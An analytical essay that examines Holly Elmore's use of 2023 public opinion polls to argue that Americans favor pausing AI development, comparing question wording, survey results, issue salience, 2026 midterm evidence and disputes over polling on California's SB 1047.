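# Holly Elmore's use of public opinion polls to argue that Americans favor slowing AI

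## What does Holly Elmore argue from the polls?

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an international treaty to halt development of more powerful artificial intelligence. Since 2023 she has argued that most Americans already want AI slowed and regulated, and that people working on AI safety were wrong to think the public would not understand the danger. Her main evidence is surveys from the spring and summer of 2023. They came from YouGov, a commercial polling firm; the AI Policy Institute, a US group that commissions polls on AI and argues for regulation; and Rethink Priorities, a research organization.

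Elmore holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also organized for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. She then worked at Rethink Priorities, the think tank that produced one of the polls she cites. This connection gives little reason for suspicion, because the think tank's page on her, *Holly Elmore*, lists reports on rodent birth control and wild animal vocalizations, not opinion research, and its poll found less support for a pause than the others she cited in 2023. She still led PauseAI US in March 2026, when she was a guest on a WXXI News programme (Dawson, 2026, *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe*).

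### The open letter and the first polls

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write common safety protocols. If the companies did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people signed. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Within about a week of the letter, YouGov asked American adults about a pause, and Rethink Priorities followed with its own version of the question.

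Elmore had been working on animal welfare, but by July 2023 she had left her job and was raising money to campaign for a pause in AI development. In *Organizing to pause the development of AI* (Elmore, 2023), she told donors that the US public supported pausing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) until it could proceed safely. Later on the page she made the narrower claim that "just over half are already supportive of a pause." She planned to convey that support to politicians, starting with letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators. The page shows $7,356 from 33 donors.

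In a comment that same month on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Elmore (2023) credited the letter with "the revelation that the public is highly receptive" to both a moratorium and the general worry about AI. Her best-known phrase comes from a January 2024 conversation recorded for The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, in which she recalled that polls had come out "showing that there was just wild support". She said she had concluded that the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without seeming extreme, had shifted. In a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 29 February 2024, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said that the institute would never have published its letter had it listened to the AI safety community, by which she meant the researchers, funders and advocates,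 many of them effective altruists, who work on catastrophic risks from AI. The public, she said, "was ready to hear it". Around the end of 2025, Elmore told a reader of her newsletter that she took the word "pause" from the letter and had been "very inspired by the polls". She added that the Future of Life Institute helps to fund PauseAI US.

Elmore's account has stayed consistent for more than two years. The polls persuaded her that the public would be receptive to advocacy, but they were not her only motive. In a forum comment that appears to date from 2023, she wrote that she was ready to move on partly because she had lost confidence in wild animal welfare as a cause. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said she was drawn in most by knowing something about advocacy when almost nobody in AI safety did.

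### What she means by a pause

Elmore wants a much larger halt than the one in the letter. She told The Inside View that it should be indefinite and global, and should cover any training that takes significantly more resources than existing models did. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast suggested that it would apply roughly to models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but not to safety research or general work on hardware and software. Elmore agreed that this is the example her organization generally gives. But she would not promise to exempt those fields permanently, because she defines the pause by its outcome, which is that no dangerous capabilities emerge before people can manage the danger. Her usual example of a mechanism is limiting computing power, and her model for enforcement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

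Elmore does not offer a date or a test for ending the pause. She said humanity might reasonably take a century to learn how to make advanced AI safe, and might find that nobody can. She thinks companies have to prove that their product is safe, and that the public doesn't have to give them a list of conditions for resuming. She also rejects what some writers call a surgical pause, which would begin only when AI is close to the dangerous point, because she argues that nobody knows where that point is.

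Support for a six-month pause in the early polls does not necessarily mean support for an open-ended one, since someone can favor six months of caution and expect the laboratories to resume work afterward. Elmore knows the difference and told the podcast's host that people often confuse the two demands. In the same interview, she described the spring polls modestly, saying that pollsters "weren't really asking about slowing down" yet and that she thought the answers on a six-month pause were largely positive. But on her 2023 fundraising page, she had described the public as supporting a pause "until we can proceed safely", which is her own demand and not the letter's.

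### The steps of the argument

In September 2023 Elmore set out her case for taking AI risk to the public. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. Majorities of American adults already worry about AI, distrust technology executives to regulate themselves, and favor slowing or pausing development.
2. Politicians hear mainly from the AI industry.
3. When voters make their demand visible, through polls, letters, calls and protests, they give politicians cover to regulate against the industry's wishes.
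4. People who care about the risk should therefore organize the public, while others continue to work with companies and officials from the inside.

The last step of the argument uses a distinction Elmore brought from animal advocacy. "Inside game" means working within an institution to change it, and "outside game" means putting pressure on it from outside. In her July 2023 comment, Elmore argued that The Humane League, which negotiates welfare commitments with food companies, depends on louder groups such as PETA and Direct Action Everywhere for its success. She thought AI safety had the negotiators but not the louder groups. Several people had told her they were afraid that if they displeased AI companies, the companies would stop cooperating with the organizations that test their models for dangerous abilities. In her view, public pressure would give those organizations more bargaining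 power too.

Elmore's strategy does not depend entirely on winning a treaty. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, written around the end of 2025, she complained that effective altruists treat PauseAI as a desperate last attempt "instead of a strategy that works at all doses". On this view, a campaign for a full halt makes licensing or mandatory testing look moderate. If she is right, a poll showing a majority for regulation helps her even if it shows no majority for the kind of pause she wants.

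Polls can support the claim about majorities, subject to how the pollsters worded their questions, but they cannot show whom politicians listen to. Lobbying records or the diaries of congressional offices would be better evidence for that, and Elmore cited neither when she made the claim on her fundraising page. Her colleague Felix De Simone provided some evidence in late 2024. He reported that he had met 16 congressional offices for PauseAI US and that many had not yet heard of the risk that people might lose control of AI. That is a small number of offices, and De Simone was lobbying them, so he was not a neutral observer. His report also doesn't quite show what the argument needs, since an office that hasn't heard of a risk may not have heard much from the industry either.

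To argue that public pressure would move politicians, Elmore pointed to the abolition of slavery, votes for women and Prohibition, though she admitted that causation is hard to prove in such cases. The larger problem is that all three movements won the laws they sought, and a fair test would also include campaigns that had majority support but failed. The abolitionists and suffragists also had followers who organized their lives around the cause, whereas answering a survey takes only a few minutes.

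The recommendation to organize also needs evidence that opinion polls can't provide, about what advocacy achieves for its cost compared with other work. In 2023, Elmore favored advocacy because hardly anyone was doing it, it was cheap, and people without technical training could help. A commenter under *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* asked her what PauseAI's wins and costs had been so far, and how she could be confident in the approach without those figures.

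If most Americans already favor slowing AI, as Elmore argues, then an organizer's main job is to make legislators aware of that opinion, and persuading the public comes second. That makes the plan look quick and cheap, and the letter-writing parties fit it well. But the plan depends heavily on people holding that opinion firmly enough to act on it.

### Did advocates underestimate the public?

Elmore also told The Inside View that members of the AI safety community had always given the same reason for not seeking popular support or government regulation: "the public just doesn't understand the issue. It bounces off of them." She said they believed that politicians would think advocates were crazy, and that the advocates would lose whatever influence they had.

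In the same conversation, Elmore conceded that it had once been hard to raise the subject with a representative, which left technical research and influence inside the companies. In her July 2023 comment, she wrote that the public had "only just" become familiar enough with AI not to dismiss the worry, and that many of the most senior people in the field seemed to be thinking of an earlier time. On this account, their mistake was to keep their old estimate of the public after ChatGPT had made it obsolete.

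Her other explanations are harsher. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said that people in AI safety disliked advocacy and, in general, government solutions. Around the end of 2025, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she attributed most of their objections to fear of losing their reputation with the industry and their access to it. Her most serious charge is that many of them want powerful AI built. In her early forum comment, Elmore described her shock at how attached many were to creating superintelligence, even though they thought extinction was a serious possibility, because they hoped to reach the Singularity, when machine intelligence would transform human life. She wondered whether the community could have sought regulation sooner. By June 2025 she no longer expressed doubt, writing in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she opened in 2022, that the rationalists,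 a movement that overlaps with effective altruism, "wanted the Singularity and to imagine colonizing Galaxies more than to protect people".

These explanations support two different claims, which Elmore tends to treat as one even though the evidence for each is different. Someone with an outdated picture of the public would underestimate it. But people who want superintelligence, or want to stay on good terms with OpenAI, would avoid public campaigning even if they knew exactly what the public thinks. A favorable poll would not correct any mistake of theirs, and they might not welcome it.

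Some responses to the polls support her claim that people underestimated public support. When the first YouGov result reached a forum popular with AI safety researchers in the spring of 2023, one reader called it totally unexpected, and another welcomed it as a rare piece of good news. Others raised objections. One said that the question mentioned a thousand technology leaders in favor of a pause and no opponents. Another thought that the public had no opinions yet on extinction from AI, so the wording would decide the answer. A third asked how anyone would enforce a pause if China refused to join. The surprised readers had evidently expected less support, but the objectors were disputing the result's meaning or usefulness, and their comments don't show what level of support they had expected.

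A similar exchange followed when Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, defended responsible scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). Under these policies, AI companies promise to stop at specified danger points unless protective measures are in place. Christiano agreed that a durable, global and well-enforced pause would reduce risk further. But he thought it "politically and practically challenging" and unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk, because the world was not united around reducing that risk. A commenter replied that he was underestimating the public. The commenter wrote that effective altruists had assumed for so many years that ordinary people could not grasp AI risk that they kept to technical and policy work out of habit, although films had been showing people dangerous machines since *Metropolis*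 in 1927.

That reply is good support for Elmore's description of the old belief, since it comes from someone else in the community. It is a weaker answer to Christiano, who was writing about the whole world and worried that if only the West paused large training runs, development would move to places with looser rules. American polls are not evidence about whether that would happen. Christiano also wrote that the public *should* demand more safety than companies would volunteer, which suggests he didn't think the subject was beyond them.

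Other insiders had a low opinion of the public but did not misjudge its mood. In another discussion of the same company policies, one participant did not trust the median voter to judge whether building larger models was safe, and preferred technical standards. The other participant expected the public to stay more cautious than the experts. According to a later essay on the American public's dislike of AI, people who work on AI safety often dismiss that dislike as ignorant, backward-looking or misdirected. People who dismiss an opinion this way usually know that it exists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article, described a technical community that sounded the alarm before it had built a broad coalition. That fits Elmore's complaint about neglect, whatever the community had assumed about public opinion.

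The testimony on motives is divided. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast that reactions to the letter varied widely and that some safety staff at the companies were more positive than she had expected. They told her that they would obviously pause if they could, but "We just thought it was impossible." They were pessimistic about politics and showed no wish to race. When Elmore accused effective altruists of cowardice in June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed with the gist in the same thread and said he had struggled with the problem himself while he worked there. He wrote that the companies had made it cool to race and uncool to say that racing might kill everyone. The commenter Denkenberger disagreed about how widespread the problem was. He guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase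 the overall risk, at least for now, and that most would also oppose what the companies were doing. He said an accelerationist minority had let Elmore down.

He also asked her whether she had seen any polls on the matter. She answered without citing one, and his own estimate was a guess. Although Elmore argues from surveys about the American public, her description of her former colleagues relies on private conversations and on what she saw in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her testimony deserves some weight, because she knew these people for a decade and Kokotajlo and others support parts of it, but it cannot establish how common the underestimate was.

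When Elmore was pressed on this again around the end of 2025, under *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she narrowed her charge. She wrote that younger and less involved effective altruists like the idea of a pause, "just like 70-80% of the public like it if it's explained to them", and that her complaint was about the core community in the Bay Area. The 70-80% figure is well above the support for a pause in the 2023 polls, and it applies only if someone explains the idea first. The narrower charge is harder to check. A survey of effective altruists at large would mostly reach people she no longer accuses. The funders and company staff she does accuse have now seen several years of published polls, so their memory of what they once expected would be unreliable.

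## What did the polls she cites ask, and what did they find?

Elmore's claim about the American public is easier to check than her charge against former colleagues, because the pollsters published their questions and totals. In her September 2023 case for advocacy, she relied on four surveys, three of them about a pause. She wrote that YouGov found 58 to 61% support for a pause on AI research in the week after the open letter, that Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51%, and that a survey of 21 to 27 August found 58% support for a six-month pause. She reported that in the fourth, a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, 76% of US adults worried about extinction from AI, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately", and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

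### YouGov's question about a six-month pause

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for such a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% moderately), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

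To test whether that one-sided introduction had swayed people, YouGov ran another survey from 7 to 11 April, randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings. The first wording, which didn't mention the letter, got 57% support for a pause and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. The third, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits, got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least among the versions it tried.

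Elmore's 58 to 61% comes from this second survey, which began more than two weeks after the date on the letter. To her credit, she used it instead of the 69%, which would have supported her case more strongly. But "a pause on AI research" leaves out two limits in the question, "six-month" and "some kinds of", and both matter because she wants an indefinite halt.

The test of wordings was also fairly weak. With about 333 people per version, each result has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, and two versions would have to differ by more than 7 points before chance became unlikely to explain the gap. A wording effect of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed. All three groups had also just answered questions about whether AI might end humanity, which could have influenced their answers even to the bare question. The original wording drew 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, a drop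 that is hard to explain by chance. YouGov had changed the questions that came before it and surveyed citizens instead of all adults, so nobody can tell whether the drop came from the new questions, the different sample or the passage of time.

In its survey of 21 to 27 August, again of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov reported 57% support for a six-month pause, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Elmore's figure of 58% probably comes from rounding. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated into January 2024, gives 36% strong and 22% moderate support. These add up to 58%, but the sum of two rounded figures can be a point above the true total. The list also includes a June YouGov survey with 56% in favor. Elmore was therefore right that support had held up over the summer, and she kept "6-month" in her description of the August result.

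### Why Rethink Priorities found less support

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) reported the survey that Rethink Priorities paid for and ran on 14 April 2023. They recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for small payments, and kept the 2,444 who answered the questions and passed two attention checks. Before entering the survey, respondents saw only that it was about "current attitudes", so an interest in AI should not have drawn them in. They then used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered, based on the population's mix of age, education, income, party and other characteristics.

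Elsey and Moss's question mostly followed YouGov's, but it said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the figure of 1,000. It also briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders and let people choose a neutral answer. They estimated that 51% were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They suggested that their more neutral framing might explain the lower support.

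Chance explains little of the gap. For a random sample of 2,444 people, the 95% margin of error around 51% is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 2,444), or about 2 points. The YouGov figures from 7 to 11 April are much less precise because each comes from a third of the sample, so the margin for the difference between the two surveys is nearly 6 points. The gaps of 9 and 10 points with the two longer YouGov wordings are well outside that margin, but the 6-point gap with the bare question is only just outside it. Both surveys drew on people who had volunteered for online panels, so the real uncertainty is greater than these margins.

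The neutral option might seem a better explanation, since people can choose it instead of support. One way to check is to count only people who took a side. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 76% took a side and 51% were in favor, so support within that group was 67%.

| Survey and wording | For | Against | Neutral or unsure | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, supporters' case only | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
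| YouGov, 7–11 April, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, supporters' case only | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, both cases | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April, both cases | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

The extra neutral and unsure answers in the Rethink Priorities survey explain only part of the 9-point gap in support. In the closest comparison, YouGov's version that gave the arguments on both sides, 80% of respondents took a side. If 80% had also taken a side in the Rethink Priorities survey, with the same ratio of support to opposition as it actually found, support would have been about 54%, which closes about 3 points of the gap. The extra answers would account for more if the neutral option attracted mainly lukewarm supporters, but that would not explain why opposition was also higher, at 25% against YouGov's 20%. The softer description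 of the letter, the different panel and the statistical model could each explain some of the rest.

The 51% support has a margin of error of 2 points, so it doesn't establish a majority. The two-to-one lead over opposition is much more certain, and Elsey and Moss found more support than opposition in every group they examined, with no clear difference between the parties. They also checked whether using an online sample exaggerated concern. Weighting the answers by how often people used the internet changed little, and infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI.

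### Hopes for AI in the same survey

Elmore did not mention that the Rethink Priorities respondents were fairly hopeful about AI. An estimated 48% of adults expected it to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected an even balance. A January 2023 poll by Monmouth University found that only 9% expected more good than harm. Elsey and Moss could not fully explain the difference, but they pointed out that Monmouth had offered fewer answer options and had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might bring hostile machines to mind.

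People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. But only 25% of adults opposed one, so at least 23% of adults expected more good than harm and did not oppose a pause. They may have seen it as a sensible precaution in developing a technology they wanted. That view fits a six-month delay better than a halt that Elmore says might reasonably last a century.

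The survey also asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%. Each person could pick only one cause, so some of the other 96% may also have seen AI as a danger. When Elsey and Moss asked about AI by itself, 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Still, 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Elsey and Moss expected the public to be receptive to well-designed regulation, but thought that more extreme positions might have "little mass appeal".

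### The AI Policy Institute's poll

Elmore's highest figures come from the poll that the AI Policy Institute released in August 2023. According to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Elmore described them as US adults, a somewhat wider group. People who quote the poll often mix up its results. AI Impacts lists the questions separately:

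- 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", and 12% chose developing and deploying it more quickly.
- 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately", and 8% chose speeding up. Respondents had first read brief arguments.
- 82% agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 13% disagreed.
- 76% were concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race. That total combines 24% who were extremely concerned, 19% who were very concerned and 33% who were somewhat concerned. Another 18% were not at all concerned.
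- 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed.
- 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and 25% opposed it.

The institute's release compares 72% for slowing down with 8% for speeding up, although AI Impacts lists the 8% under the other question. The release also gives two totals, 83% and 86%, for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. A larger mistake appears in the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* and in an article in Humanist Perspectives, which both give 82% as the share who preferred slowing AI down.

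Elmore avoided that mistake by quoting the words "slowly and deliberately". But she offered the figure as evidence of support for slowing AI, which the question doesn't quite measure. The only alternative was to speed up, so a voter who was content with the current pace, or who liked the sound of "deliberately", had good reason to choose the cautious answer. The 72% would have been better evidence, since "slow down" means going slower than the present pace.

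Elmore's description of the 76% matches the poll question better than the AI Policy Institute's own summary does. She wrote that people worry about extinction, whereas the institute wrote that they *believe* AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. But the total depends on which answers a poll offers. The institute's voters could choose one of three degrees of concern or "not at all", so someone with a slight worry would probably have been counted in the 76%. When YouGov asked in April about AI ending the human race, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov also offered "not very concerned" and "not at all", which 23% and 17% chose in the 3 April version. The share with no concern was about the same in the institute's poll, at 18%.

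A poll by another firm, Ipsos, supports the result on technology executives, despite the one-sided wording of the original question. Ipsos asked in June 2023 whether people trusted the companies and groups developing AI to do so responsibly, and 83% did not, according to AI Impacts. However, 72% in the same survey did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so distrust of the companies does not imply confidence in the regulators Elmore wants to empower.

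She left out the 49% support for a legally enforced pause. Of all the questions in her four surveys, this one came closest to her own demand, because it specified legal force and set no six-month limit. *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*, another release from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, described the result as "about half" of voters, with Republicans in favor by two to one. Among voters who took a side, 66% supported the pause, almost the same share as in the Rethink Priorities survey. Of the same 1,001 voters, 82% supported going slowly, 72% supported slowing down and 49% supported a legally enforced pause.

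### The sponsor's interest

The AI Policy Institute is openly an advocacy group. In its launch release, it wrote that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it aimed to channel Americans' feelings about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns". That mission gives it a reason to choose questions that bring out concern and to lead its press releases with the highest numbers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) labels it "a pro-caution advocacy organization", and adds that Rethink Priorities and some other sponsors may have agendas too.

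YouGov's involvement is good reason to believe that real voters answered these questions and that an experienced firm handled the sampling. It does not guarantee that the questions were balanced, and YouGov has no say in which results an advocate puts in a headline. The institute published the full results, including the 49%, so outsiders can compare them. A later dispute over the institute's polls on a California AI bill was about the wording of the questions.

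### A survey that offered a middle answer

Elmore did not use the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks how Americans regard AI, especially AI that might have feelings. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. On its face, that is far less support for slowing AI than the AI Policy Institute's 72%.

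Both results can be accurate. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between slowing down and speeding up, so people who found the pace acceptable had to pick one or decline to answer. If the public had exactly the opinions that the Sentience Institute found, 23 points would have to move to slowing down and about 10 to speeding up to reach the AI Policy Institute's 72% and 12%. The 30% who thought the pace was fine, plus a few of the uncertain, would be enough. The two surveys had different samples, so this shows only that the results are compatible, but it suggests that some of the 72% preferred caution even though they had no complaint about the current speed.

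A March 2023 survey by the research firm Public First points the same way. It came before YouGov first asked about a pause, and its options included continuing at around the same pace. According to AI Impacts, 39% chose that option, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. In the same survey, 48% thought banning new AI research was a bad idea and 24% thought it was a good one. Opinion on the pace has since moved towards Elmore's view. In mid-2026, 65% told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly.

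On other questions, the Sentience Institute's results supported her argument more strongly than those she cited. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 69% support for a six-month pause and 63% for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. But 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, while 37% opposed it when the institute asked about opposition. Those shares add up to 108%, so some people probably agree with whichever version they read. Since only 49% said AI was moving too fast, at least a fifth of respondents backed the pause without saying so.

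## Do such polls measure real political support?

One commenter on Elmore's September 2023 case for advocacy accepted her figures but suggested that, if the public already wants to go "slowly and deliberately", campaigners could stop trying to build public support and work on policymakers directly. Another replied that people might vaguely agree with the idea without yet actively supporting a specific policy. Most Americans backed a pause when YouGov asked, but the commenter saw evidence of this gap in other polls, which had found that almost half of US adults "support a ban on factory farming". A stricter test would be how highly people rank AI among the issues that will guide their vote.

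### The comparison with factory farming

A survey researcher whose team had repeated the Sentience Institute's factory farming poll broadly agreed but expected a smaller gap for AI. Unlike a pause on AI, a ban on factory farming conflicts with what most respondents see as their own interest, because they go on eating animal products. People also know that factory farming has a bad reputation, so some may support a ban because it seems the right thing to say. The researcher's team had looked briefly for such answers on AI and found no sign of them in either direction. More careful questions can also reduce the problem. In the team's own versions of the factory farming poll, support fell to about 15%. The researcher concluded that some questions produce misleadingly high support, even on a well-known survey panel, but that high support in a survey is not meaningless in general.

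That fall in support for banning factory farms, from almost half to about 15%, gives a rough standard for judging the pause polls. The nearest equivalent for AI comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked a more neutral version of YouGov's question and found 51% support, where YouGov had found 57 to 61%. Support for a six-month pause therefore fell much less under more careful questioning than support for banning factory farms did. The argument from self-interest may weaken with time, though. Elmore warned in the same post that people will be less willing to pause once society becomes "entangled" with advanced AI and likes using it.

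Another answer to the suggestion to go straight to policymakers was that campaigners have to keep the public aware so that existing support does not slip, because the industry will keep opposing regulation even after new laws pass. This is a fair reason to keep campaigning in public, but it also implies that people may not hold the opinion very firmly.

### Does AI decide how people vote?

An essay from early 2026 on Americans' dislike of AI applied a test close to the commenter's. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so respondents can name AI without having to find it on a list. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in "advancement of computers/technology", the category that includes AI. The share has hardly risen since. Gallup (2026) recorded less than 0.5% in every month from January to July except April,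 when it was 1%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1% for August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

This is a very demanding test. In the same month, only 1% named abortion, 1% named the environment, and fewer than 0.5% named guns, yet politicians still treat those subjects as politically risky. Some worry about AI may also be counted under other categories, such as jobs or the cost of living.

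*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found the same low ranking in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want the public to mobilize, so they had no reason to play down its concern. Their result makes it harder to treat the 76% who told the AI Policy Institute they were concerned about extinction as people ready to act on it. But Elmore has argued that a pause would also address job losses and misinformation.

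The November 2026 midterm elections provided more direct evidence, though much of it concerns data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, placing data centers 14th of 15 issues (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

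Exit polls seemed to show the opposite. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described data centers as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Christian Britschgi went further in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), writing that a majority had called data centers a top issue. But voters in the NBC poll could call any number of issues a factor, and 90% said so of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living and 74% of the war in Iran. Only 23% called AI and data centers crucial. The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), found a similar share, about one in four.

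Question wording explains part of the disagreement, because many people will say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes it did. In an experiment, TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. With fewer than 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, and the gap was 24. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but that cannot explain a difference between two random halves of one sample.

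Local ballots are better evidence of commitment than polls, because people had to do more than answer a pollster. By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. By Mills's count, that side won 40 of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to put four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% voted to overturn them, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. These results don't represent the country, because the votes took place only where someone cared enough to force one or a council chose to hold one.

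Elmore wants to limit computing power, and a town that refuses a data center limits it slightly, but the voters mostly had other reasons. When TrueDot asked people what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters were evenly split, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. Opposition was weakest at the national level, where Elmore's pause would start before becoming global. However, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quoted, thought wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw data centers.

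Candidates who opposed data centers did well in the midterms. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 "AI boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which may also have been high because Republicans in Congress generally favored data centers. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, but Republicans still voted mostly for their own party's candidates.

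Voters may still want action on an issue that does not decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This result helps Elmore more than the 1% hurts her, because her argument depends on politicians feeling safe regulating AI, which they can do without expecting the issue to win or lose them a seat. The result helps less with her case for a global halt, which would require politicians to spend years on the issue against a well-funded industry. Leading the Future, a political network that supports candidates friendly to AI, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025.

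### Two questions about one bill

Critics have also objected to the wording of polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), in a dispute that did not involve Elmore. In 2024 California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to prepare safety plans. The American Prospect reported in August that AIPI had just found 70% support for the bill. That month, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition, in a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting to oppose the bill.

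AIPI's respondents first read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers who "did not take appropriate precautions" liable if their models caused catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the full text of AIPI's July question, which begins with the same description. The table shows it alongside the Chamber's question and a later one that AIPI wrote with a critic of the bill.

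| | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI, July | AIPI and critic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Creates a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | Requires safety tests; makes careless developers liable for catastrophic harm | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue |
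| Case in favor | None | AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons | AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons |
| Case against | Companies might leave and take investment and jobs with them | Red tape would harm innovation, drive companies out and hit small developers hardest | Power could become concentrated in a few companies, and open-source AI would suffer |
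| For | 28% | 59% | 62% |
| Against | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| For, among those who took a side | 38% | 75% | 71% |

Just before this question, the Chamber's respondents had also read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The warning about small startups was misleading, because the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called it a push question, one that steers people towards an answer, and was surprised that it drew only 46% opposition.

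AIPI's wording was also slanted, but less than the Chamber's. Few people will defend a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take precautions, and the description left out the new state office. When AIPI asked about the parts of the bill separately in July, 74% supported requiring safety measures and 53% supported creating the office. But AIPI did give the opponents' case, including the warning that companies would leave, and respondents still favored the bill by almost three to one. The Chamber's result is therefore probably due more to how it described the bill, and to its omission of the case in favor, than to the argument about jobs.

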